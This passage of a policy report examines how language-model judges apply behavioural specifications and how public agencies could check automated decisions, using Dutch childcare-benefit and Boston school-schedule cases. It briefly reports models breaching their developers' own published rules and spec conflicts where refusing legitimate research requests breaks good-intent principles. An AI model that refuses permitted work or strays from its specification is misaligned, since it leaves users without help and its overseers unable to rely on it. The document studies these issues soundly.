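A difference in strictness can't fully explain the judges' disagreements. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged many more answers than o3, but if strictness were the only difference, o3 would have flagged only answers that Claude also flagged, and the two would have disagreed on 12.6% of answers. They disagreed on 32.5%, and o3 flagged about a fifth of the answers that Claude passed. One of these explained how banks assess loans. Claude accepted it as an educational example, while o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer that it wasn't professional financial advice.

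A standard may even be impossible to satisfy. If five models respond to a request in very different ways and all breach the specification, perhaps no answer could comply. A majority of the judges flagged all five answers in 0.7% of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found real contradictions. For example, when a user asked for risky information that might have a legitimate research use, refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions, but answering broke a safety principle.

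But judges can disagree for reasons unrelated to the standard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training also affect how models behave, and that their scenarios are synthetic and built from values that Claude models express. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues add in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) that the method can miss a contradiction if every model resolves it the same way.

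Researchers split a specification into 405 rules, grouped those about related behaviour, and asked a language model to find pairs that conflict. For each pair, the model had to describe a concrete situation where both rules apply, explain why no behaviour satisfies both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Without those requirements, the same model reported 221 conflicts, of which the reviewers confirmed only three.

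One confirmed conflict arises because the specification requires models to obey local law and to tell users about anything they leave out for legal reasons, but a law might require an omission and forbid mentioning it. A benefits agency could face this conflict if it had to give reasons for a refusal and keep a fraud inquiry secret. The whole search cost about $56, so an agency could afford to run one on its guidelines before asking any judge to apply them. It would still need people to reject the false alarms, which made up more than half of the reports.

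### When judges agree on a bad answer

Agreement doesn't show that the standard is good either. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested whether AI developers' models follow the developers' own published rules, using 20 generated prompts for each rule. In the main comparison, each developer's model answered the prompts and then judged its own answers. On average, Anthropic's answers complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These figures don't rank the companies, because each model was tested against a different document, but they show that a model can fail a standard even when it judges its own answers.

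Most models scored badly on an OpenAI rule about preventing imminent harm. Under the rule, a model should try to prevent harm but offer only generic advice, with a disclaimer that it lacks expertise. When models gave CPR instructions, the judges marked them as non-compliant, which applied the rule's wording correctly but defeated its purpose.

A language model judge could wrongly fail a benefits official for accepting a late document from a claimant in hospital if the rubric mentions the deadline but not the reason for it. Several judges with the same rubric would probably all make this mistake, so comparing their verdicts wouldn't reveal it. Human reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the cases on which every judge agreed.

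### Combining the answers to a rubric

A letter might respond to the claimant's explanation but fail to mention the right to appeal. The overall verdict can then be unclear even though every question in the rubric has a clear answer. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the verdict depends on the way the answers are combined. They used lists of principles that language models had derived from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. A model first recorded which answer each principle favoured. The researchers then chose a winner in two ways, by counting the principles that favoured each answer and by giving a model judge the whole list and letting it decide.

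Given the same principles, the two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The other 27% of results therefore depended on how the methods combined the principles, which the list didn't specify.

Clifford and colleagues also compared how models applied single principles. When two models both classed a principle as applicable, their answers about which response it favoured matched about 73% of the time. When one model was asked repeatedly, its answers matched about 81% of the time, so a good part of the disagreement between models may come from instability rather than different interpretations of the words.

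Filtering out weak principles and rewriting vague ones raised the agreement between vote counting and the model judge from 73% to 78%. It also nearly closed the gap in accuracy, with vote counting predicting people's choices 64.6% of the time and the judge 65.5%. An agency would therefore lose little accuracy by asking the judge only to answer the rubric's questions and combining the answers with a published rule. Under a priority rule, for example, a letter might fail if it hints at dishonesty without a finding, and otherwise pass if it meets the other two criteria. Claimants can read such a rule and object to it.

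### Narrowing a rule's readings

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tries to make language-model judges agree more by borrowing two methods from the law. Five models applied 56 rules, adapted from the principles Anthropic published for Claude, to real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

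The first method leaves the rule unchanged and tells every judge how to read it. One instruction was to read narrowly and keep to the wording, another was to read broadly and follow the purpose, and ten more came from detailed principles that American courts use. On the five most disputed rules, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no instruction. But an instruction that reduced disagreement on one rule did not always reduce it on another.

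The second method is to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and another applied each one under all twelve reading instructions. The researchers kept wordings that produced little disagreement among the verdicts, measured by entropy. With two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 if all twelve agree and 1 if they split evenly.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
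|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Discourage and oppose torture and other cruelty | Do not promote or condone torture and other cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |

The improvement is large, but the second revision also weakens the rule. Hardly any conversations are about torture, and judges could disagree over whether a soup recipe "opposes" it. The revision removes that doubt by only requiring that a response not promote torture. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, although He and colleagues accept that revisions can shift a rule's meaning and depart from what its makers intended.

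An agency that rewords a standard so that judges apply it more consistently could easily change what the standard requires. For example, judges would agree more about "officials must not obstruct vulnerable claimants" than about "officials must help vulnerable claimants", but under the first version claimants would lose their right to help. A program that searches for the most consistent wording will tend to find such changes, because duties to refrain are often easier to check than duties to act. Whoever has the authority to amend the standard should approve the new wording and any instruction to read it narrowly or broadly.

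### Measuring ambiguity with DELTA

Before rewriting its standards, an agency needs to know which of them are unclear. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a score called DELTA. Raters read a rule and a concrete case, and answer two questions: does the rule permit this, and does it prohibit this? A rater who firmly thinks the rule permits the act counts as 1, one who firmly thinks it prohibits the act counts as 0, and one who answers no to both questions counts as 0.5. If *m* is the average, the score for that case is:

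score = 4 × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose the benefits agency lets officials extend a deadline "for good reason", and an official extends one because the claimant's phone broke. Seven of ten raters firmly say the rule permits this and three firmly say it does not. The average is 0.7, so the score is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. The score ranges from 0, when all the raters firmly agree, to 1, when the average is 0.5. The rule's overall score is the average of the scores for all the cases.

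The score can also be split into the part that comes from raters' own doubts and the part that comes from differences between them.

| Ten raters' answers | Average | Score | From raters' own doubts | From differences between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 permits, 3 prohibits | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 10 neither | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 permits, 2 prohibits, 4 neither | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

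In the second row, all ten raters agree that the rule doesn't cover the case, and the score is at its maximum. Kappa would not detect this gap, because it measures only whether raters give the same answer. The agency would fix the problem in the first row by choosing between two readings, and the problem in the second by adding a provision.

Finding ten people to rate every case is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also had language models invent the cases and rate them while playing opposed roles, such as a university administrator and a student activist. They tested this on 20 university speech policies they had written, ranging from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to precise wording based on the legal test for incitement. American adults applied the policies to 20 real campus controversies. Each policy had 30 raters, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents.

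Scores from simulated and human raters had a moderate correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean that both ranked the policies identically. With only 20 policies, the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to above 0.7. Simulating raters still matched the human scores much better than asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was.

An agency could use simulated raters to decide which standards to examine first. It shouldn't compare its scores with another agency's, because the scores depend on the cases and raters used. Dong and colleagues also warn that simulated raters could make it look as if an agency had consulted people when it had not.

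### From chat models to agency decisions

The agreement figures from the stress test, SpecEval, and Clifford's and He's experiments all concern general chat models' answers to users. They may not carry over to agency decisions, and it isn't obvious whether agreement there would be higher or lower.

Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios to force a conflict, whereas most refusal letters are routine, so judges would probably agree on more of them. Agencies can also give the judge court decisions and official guidance that rule out some readings of a legal standard. But a benefits file can contain years of letters and have documents missing, while a chatbot scenario may be a single paragraph. A judge that misses one phone note can reach the wrong verdict even when the standard is clear.

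The stress test and SpecEval also used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may make fewer mistakes when reading a file, but they can't find an answer that the standard doesn't contain. Clifford's point about combining criteria depends less on the model, because any rubric with several criteria needs a rule for mixed results.

DELTA's campus policies resemble an agency's standards more than the others do, because an institution would apply them to people. But members of the public rated them, and trained officials might have agreed more with one another because they share habits as well as knowledge.

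An agency therefore has to measure agreement on its own closed files. It should include some decisions that a tribunal overturned, because these come with an independent legal answer. It should report results for these cases separately, since cases that reach a tribunal are harder than average and would understate how well the models judge ordinary letters.

### Should a standard stay open?

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that disagreement can be worth keeping. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a language model picking one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case because some passages allude to sex acts, but a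 yes-or-no answer hides that.

They describe several harms. Officials who receive a finished answer may stop thinking about what a standard is for. Power over the standard's meaning moves from courts and agencies, which have to justify their readings, to the companies that train the models. If many agencies use the same model, one reading can become the default everywhere without anyone choosing it.

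They therefore criticise He and colleagues for trying to reduce disagreement. When judges disagree in 85% of conversations about what serves "humanity's benefit", Gur-Arieh and colleagues see this as a sign that reasonable people hold different moral views. They think unanimity could be more worrying, because it would give the impression that only one reading was possible.

He and colleagues accept that ambiguity can be useful, but argue that legal systems can tolerate it because they have appeals, precedents and published reasons, which a model applying vague principles usually lacks. American courts may still strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Two claimants with the same facts should also get the same answer, and a vague standard gives an official more room to favour one of them.

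One of the weaker defences of vagueness is that it helps opponents agree. Dong and colleagues tested this on four discussions on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. One was about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three were about climate policy in Austria. Vaguer statements did not win broader support from the opposing groups. In a British experiment where an AI system drafted compromise statements for small groups, vaguer drafts got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, but opposition barely changed.

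This is evidence against using vague wording to win over the public, though Dong and colleagues measured vagueness with simulated raters and did not check those scores against how people read the statements. The evidence applies less to legislators, who may accept a vague clause because they want to pass the rest of the bill.

The better defence is that nobody can list in advance every situation a standard will have to cover. This applies to some of the agency's standards more than others. Claimants need to know how long they have to reply, so "a reasonable time" could become 28 days, with extensions for good reason. "Respectful" is harder to replace with a rule, because an official can follow any list of approved phrases and still write a humiliating letter.

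When a standard is left open to interpretation, an agency can use a language model to find borderline cases without letting it decide them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a method from content moderation in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdict changes with the wording, the case goes to the people who write the policy. A benefits agency could do the same with its letters and ask its reviewers to record their reasons for each borderline decision. Officials could follow those reasons in later cases, and claimants would have something specific to challenge.

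## Running the check inside an agency

A check's verdict helps claimants only if someone is required to act on it. Before the hypothetical benefits agency runs its first check, it should decide when each check will take place, who is responsible for the threshold, and what happens after a failed check.

| When | What the agency checks | Who owns the threshold | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | The supplier's evidence, and the agency's own test on closed claims | Head of the agency | No contract |
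| Before launch | The whole process, including letters, appeals and staff training | Head of the agency | No launch |
| At each decision | Reasons, deadlines and the official responsible | Head of benefits | The decision waits for an official |
| Every quarter | Gaps between groups, overruled flags and upheld appeals | The minister | An investigation, and suspension beyond a stated limit |

The threshold's owner needs the authority to make the value choice behind it. A project manager would be a poor owner, because they would have an incentive to lower the threshold to rescue a late launch.

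Passing the check allows a system to move only to the next step. A system that passed before purchase must pass again before launch, because by then the agency has connected it to real forms and staff.

An undetermined verdict needs its own rule. Before launch, the agency can treat it as a fail, since nobody depends on the system yet. Once claims are coming in, the rule should depend on who would have to wait. If the program can't determine whether a refusal is lawful, the agency can hold the letter and give an official five days to decide. Holding a doubtful approval would leave the claimant waiting for money because the program couldn't reach a verdict, so the agency might pay first and check later. The Dutch gang exploited that kind of arrangement, so it probably suits only small amounts.

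### Evidence before a purchase

Governments buy most of their AI systems from private suppliers, so the first check depends heavily on what suppliers disclose. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of American state and local governments gives to suppliers. It scores 39 completed forms with a published rubric that rates each disclosure as minimal, partial or substantive, and also draws on interviews with nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

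Suppliers did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score for describing training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so an agency would struggle to compare two products.

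The interviews help to explain this. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and suppliers often treat them as advertising. Suppliers also worry about competitors and legal risk. Agencies want evidence that a product is safe and suits their needs, but the coalition's review mainly checks whether a form is complete. A form that lists "high accuracy" without a figure could pass.

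The scores measure disclosure, so a supplier whose form gives little detail may still have a good product. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest using the forms to start a conversation. An agency could ask for the missing figures, then write them into the contract along with the test data and date.

The agency will need someone who can judge the answers. For *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) asked a Harvard research group to find ways around a World Economic Forum checklist while obeying its wording. Most of the tricks relied on reading a requirement narrowly. For example, a supplier could report equal accuracy for two groups even if the system wrongly labelled members of one group high-risk and members of the other low-risk. A buyer with no training in machine learning might accept the equal accuracy as proof of fairness.

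Some systems never go through the checklist. Officials told Zick and colleagues about a city that used cameras and AI to study parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. The project was too cheap to trigger the full procurement process. In another case, a government bought a welfare case-management product without planning for AI, but an AI component decided the order in which caseworkers saw claims. Agencies in Brazil build most of their AI themselves, so procurement rules don't cover most of it. A check should therefore start whenever a system affects decisions about people, whatever it cost and whoever built it.

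Benchmarks do little to fill the gaps in suppliers' evidence. In their review of agent benchmarks, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 20.7% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness and only one paper reported both. Just eight benchmarks tested linked tasks specific to the public sector, and these covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security.

A language model sorted the papers, using definitions that the researchers had refined by labelling 54 papers themselves. Agreement between the model and the researchers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 1.00 for cost and 0.79 for fairness, but only 0.29 for whether a benchmark tested a linked process. The researchers argue that the model generally marked criteria as met more often than they did, so it is unlikely to have overlooked a complete benchmark. But it judged only 15.2% of papers relevant to the public sector, while the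 human labellers judged 23.5% relevant. The main finding still seems to hold, because hardly any paper reports both cost and fairness, and the model was reliable on those two criteria.

### Versions, waivers and the right to stop

A verdict applies to one version of a system, so the log should record, for each decision, the policy in force and the versions of the model, thresholds and checking program the agency used.

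Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose checking AI systems continuously. A program called the Inspector needs complete, current and verifiable information about the system. When it finds a breach, it must identify the faulty item, such as a dataset with too many errors, and the provision concerned. A second program, the Mechanic, repairs the fault and calls the Inspector again, and the cycle repeats until the system passes.

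Human staff would also benefit from reports this precise. Automatic repair is harder to accept in a benefits agency, because a retrained model may select different people for review, and the person responsible for the threshold should approve that change first. The repairs also stop as soon as the system passes the Inspector's check, so if the Inspector's interpretation of a rule is wrong, the Mechanic will build the mistake into the system.

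Some changes are too small to need a full new check. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must reassess a system if it upgrades the system's analytical abilities, applies it to a different population or uses it for another service. It doesn't have to reassess the system for security patches or for retraining that doesn't significantly affect how the system works.

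The agency can test whether retraining changed which claims are flagged by running both versions on the same 1,000 old claims. Suppose each version flags 140 claims, but only 90 claims are on both lists. Retraining has then removed the flag from 50 claims and added it to 50 others, even though the total is the same.

The cases can also change while the software stays the same. Zick and colleagues imagine a new guideline that lowers the recommended age for cancer screening. A program that detects tumours would then receive scans from younger patients, which may look different from the scans it was trained on.

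Sometimes an agency can't meet a requirement in time and needs a waiver. The waiver should name the requirement, the reason, the official who granted it and the date it ends, because a waiver with no end date in practice changes the rule.

Appeals can reveal violations that the program missed. If a tribunal overturns a refusal that passed every check, the agency should add the case to the tests for the program's next version.

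A named official outside the project also needs the power to stop the system. That power is of little use if nobody can process claims without the software, because stopping it would also stop payments. The agency should keep a manual procedure and rehearse it.

### What 585 alarms mean

Suppose the agency makes 10,000 decisions and 1% of them break a rule. A checking program catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other decisions.

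| | Breaks the rule | Follows the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are real. The program wrongly flags a small share of lawful decisions, but there are 9,900 of them, so false alarms far outnumber violations.

If an official needs half an hour to review each alarm, the reviews take about 293 hours, including 248 spent on false alarms. This works out to 3.25 hours for each violation found. Reading all 10,000 files would take 5,000 hours, or 50 for each violation, so the program is still very useful. But a national agency that made 10,000 decisions a week would need about eight full-time officials to review the alarms. If it hired only four, the queue would grow every week unless they spent half as long on each file.

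The agency could make the program less sensitive. Suppose a different setting catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful decisions. It raises 179 alarms, of which 80 are real, and saves 203 hours. It also misses ten more violations, so the original setting takes about 20 extra hours for each additional violation it finds. That time may be well spent preventing an unlawful refusal, but hardly finding a missing reference number. The threshold's owner should make this choice separately for each rule.

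The share of alarms that are real falls as the agency breaks the rule less often. If only 0.2% of decisions broke the rule, the original program would raise 517 alarms, of which 18 would be real. A manager who saw only that share might conclude that the program had got worse.

The contract should also define "false positive". Here it means a lawful decision that the program flags, but Marino and Lane use it for a system that passes despite breaking the rules. A supplier who followed their usage could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of the decisions its program passes are lawful, even though a program that passed every decision would score 99% on the same measure.

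### How well people correct automated advice

Each alarm goes to an official, whose judgement may be no better than the program's. Zick and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to rely too much on algorithmic recommendations, because the system seems intelligent or because agreeing takes less thought. They don't say how often this happens, but officials in the Dutch childcare scandal seem to have done the same. Training may not be enough. Zick and colleagues think agencies need specialists to design how an official and a system share a decision, and warn that it is hard to monitor whether they actually share it.

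Frequent false alarms could create the opposite habit. An official who dismissed all 585 alarms unread would be right 85% of the time, and may be tempted to do so after a few weeks. If tired reviewers recognise only 60% of the 90 real alarms, the agency corrects 54 of its 100 violations.

The agency can measure how often reviewers recognise violations by adding closed files with known answers to the queue, without telling reviewers which ones they are. Suppose they recognise 28 violations out of 40, or 70%. Combined with the program's 90%, that suggests the agency is correcting about 63% of violations. With only 40 files, the reviewers' true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

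In a sample of cases, officials could also record their own view before they see the program's advice. The agency would then learn how often the advice changes their minds and whether they were right to change them.

### Official regimes in late 2026

Canada, the United States and the European Union have written assessment rules for government AI, but none of these rules ranks the values it covers.

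| Regime | Values covered | What happens when they conflict | What a machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests, the environment | Points for every kind of risk go into one total | Adds up points from answers that staff enter |
| US minimum practices for high-impact AI | Safety, privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, cost | An official can waive a safeguard | Whatever tests the agency chooses |
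| US rules on "unbiased" models | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | The agency decides | Nothing compulsory, though suppliers may report test scores |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | All fundamental rights | The body using the system decides | Nothing compulsory |

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's assessment is the closest of the four to a machine-checkable rule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. A system's share of the risk points places it in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. If the department earns at least 80% of the precaution points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score.

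Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 precaution points, its score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. With 61, it stays at Level III. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision and the head of the department to approve the system at Level III. Level II requires neither, so one precaution point can determine whether a person has to decide each case.

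The instructions also tell staff to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. This is cautious for questions about precautions, but for questions about risk it scores an unknown risk as a low one. A department that knows little about a purchased system could therefore end up with a lower level than one that has studied it.

Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can challenge the answers. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system show 30 risk points and a Level I rating, so the department needed no peer review and didn't have to notify claimants. The record contains the department's own answers, and departments have to provide supporting documents only on request. Scores from different years may not be comparable. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the government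 has changed the scoring method over time, and the responsible team calls the assessment a work in progress.

### US minimum practices and waivers

The American rules have stricter consequences. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and invite feedback. An independent reviewer inside the agency examines the impact assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this or stop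 using the system.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground lets the agency put its operations ahead of a safeguard. The officer must give written reasons for each waiver, report it to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew the waiver every year. The National Archives is stricter and allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

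The memorandum exempts small pilots that the chief AI officer has certified, while Canada covers any pilot that affects real people. The American definition of AI also leaves out systems that follow only human-written rules, so the minimum practices probably wouldn't apply to a fixed formula like Robodebt's. Canada covers rule-based systems that assist or replace an official's judgement, but it exempts automated calculations, and a department might argue that averaging someone's income is just a calculation.

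Agencies report on their AI in public inventories. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what they contained in April 2026, after its reporters had contacted 28 agencies:

- Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, where the requirements didn't apply.
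- NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.
- The Energy Department reclassified two high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system.
- Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update. Homeland Security was using a facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, in law enforcement.

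Hardly any agency had used a waiver. The Energy Department had one, for a document search tool that it didn't class as high-impact. Agencies may have found the practices manageable, or they may have reclassified systems instead, since reclassifying a system removes all seven duties while a waiver removes only the ones it names. Reclassification can be correct, since an AI office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision. An auditor should still look at reclassified systems first, especially those that changed category just before the deadline.

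### The US rules on "unbiased" models

A second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements the executive order on "woke AI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies for large language models. Contracts must now require truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

The agency has to ask the supplier for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report biased answers. It may also ask for further evidence, such as results from tests that put matching pairs of political questions to the model. The contract should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so the agency can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a breach.

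But the memorandum sets no threshold, so two agencies could read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions. It relies mainly on suppliers' descriptions of their own products, which is also the weakness of the FactSheets. It doesn't require agencies to publish how many models failed, so the public record consists mostly of procedural documents, such as the Department of Energy's May letter explaining the rules to its buyers (2026). The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

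### The EU's postponed assessment

The EU AI Act will require public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The change is now in force. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. There are therefore no compliance records to examine yet, and an agency that already uses a system may have more than three years to prepare.

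EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, welcomes the decision to keep the assessment. But the amended law lets an agency refer to its data protection assessment where the two overlap, and EDRi fears that some bodies will claim the data protection assessment covers everything. In practice, data protection assessments tend to concentrate on data security, while some harms come from the automation itself. If the benefits agency automatically refused every incomplete claim on day 30, it could store all the data securely and still deny a sick claimant a fair chance to respond.

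The European Commission has said it is preparing guidelines with a template for the assessment. The template could include questions about which right took priority when two conflicted, and who decided.

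## What a passed check does not show

An agency that passes a check has met the written requirements, as far as the available evidence shows. If those requirements are bad, the agency can meet all of them and still do great harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a harsh repayment rule and an unlawful way of selecting suspects ruined many of the same families. A check could have caught the unlawful selection but would probably have passed the repayments.

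### The Dutch repayment rule

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out the exact amount later. Parents must pay the rest. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, traces the repayment rule to a 2005 law, long before the crackdown on fraud. Article 26 of that law stated that if a recalculation produced an amount to recover, the parent "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". Under the tax authority's all-or-nothing approach, parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share had to return the whole year's benefit, even if they had acted in good faith.

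Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the government advances €9,000, and the parent pays €800 of the remaining €1,000, leaving 2% of the total unpaid. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the parent owes the government €9,000. If the benefit instead shrinks in proportion to the unpaid costs, the parent owes €180. Both results fit the wording of Article 26, which requires the parent to pay the whole recovery but doesn't define how to calculate it.

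Officials were therefore applying one reading of the law, although the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, had recommended another in 2009. Under that reading, parents who hadn't paid their share would get a reduced benefit, followed by an individual assessment. The tax authority kept to the strict reading. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the highest administrative court sided with the authority until 23 October 2019, when it reversed its position and required the authority to weigh the consequences for each parent. A program that compared repayment orders with the case law would have passed the €9,000 demand just before that ruling and failed it afterward.

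A better check might have revealed the problem sooner. Dutch administrative law already included a general rule that the harm from a decision must not be disproportionate to its purpose. The tax authority could have tested for this by dividing each repayment by the amount the parent had wrongly received. In the example, the ratio is 50, which would be hard to overlook. But the highest court held for years that the proportionality rule didn't apply to these repayments, so the authority's lawyers could have had the check removed.

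The ratio would still have been a useful warning, though the government had others. The contents list of the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice*, the first parliamentary report on the affair, records that in August 2013 ministry officials called full repayment a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. The House's later inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blames all three branches of government: the cabinet for drafting bad laws, parliament for passing them and failing to fix them, and the courts for not protecting people. An agency that took its requirements from any of these branches would have copied their mistakes.

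### The unlawful selection

An auditor checking the risk model's list of inputs could have caught the way the tax authority chose whom to investigate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as an input and gave higher scores to people who weren't Dutch citizens.

A database query would have exposed a related violation. The authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but it still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, as NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports. The data protection regulator found this processing unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

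A program that looked for a recorded reason would also have stopped many individual decisions. Between 2012 and 2019, the authority deemed some 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence. The Venice Commission cites a finding that 94% of these labels were unjustified, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parents the grounds. Amnesty International explains that a parent already labelled a fraudster got this second label by default if the debt was more than €3,000, and then couldn't repay in instalments.

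Someone still has to run the check. The tax authority didn't assess the model's risks to human rights before using it. Even a fair model would have left the repayment rule in place, so it would only have spread the ruinous repayment demands more evenly across nationalities. In July 2024 the regulator warned that agencies were still widely using discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

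### Boston's school start times

The people affected by a plan may reject it even if it is lawful and does well on every stated goal. In 2017 Boston's public schools held a contest for an algorithm to redesign their bus routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The team also produced a new schedule of school start times, meant to let teenagers sleep later, get young children home before dark, support pupils with special needs, cut costs and share the best start times fairly among racial groups.

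The law professor Ellen Goodman gives the projected results in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). Under the old schedule, 39% of white pupils started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most desirable time, and white pupils were the only group for whom this was the most common slot. Under the new schedule, about 54% of pupils in every major racial and ethnic group would have started then. The new start times could also have saved up to $15 million.

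White pupils as a group would therefore have gained too. But 84% of schools would have had to change their start times, and some young children would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. The share of pupils in the best slot does not measure how much families would have had to rearrange their lives.

The School Committee approved the policy on 6 December. When families saw the new times, more than 8,000 people signed a petition against them. WGBH (2017) reported that more than 80 parents, students and officials signed up to complain at one meeting. The MIT team noticed that most critics there came from wealthier areas. But two civil rights organisations, including the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, also opposed the plan, because poorer households are less able to adapt.

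Some objections concerned the district's own promises. WBUR (2017) described parents at the Henderson, a high school, who couldn't understand why it would open much earlier. The district wanted high schools to start later and had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile or autistic pupils. A check could have flagged the Henderson before the schedule came out, but it would not have helped families whose schools were treated as the policy intended.

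The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the schedule on 22 December because it disrupted family life more than the district had intended. In his letter, which appears in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he maintained that the schedule "would achieve our goal of supporting academic success for all ages".

A check on public consultation might have passed as well. The district had spent 18 months on outreach and held 17 meetings, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), and Goodman estimates that the process reached about 10,000 people. But the district hadn't made clear how much start times would change, and it hadn't let families try out the model. Families could object to their own school's new time only after the committee had voted.

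One reply is that the explicit figures made the argument possible. The old schedule was unequal too, but nobody had needed to publish a target for it. Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that a civil liberties campaigner asked him to co-sign an article calling for more democratic use of such algorithms, but he saw the case differently. EPIC's *Joi Ito on AI and Real World Fairness* (2018) summarises his view that the case exposed privilege and showed the value of transparency. Ito thought people would have considered the new schedule better overall if they had understood its aims.

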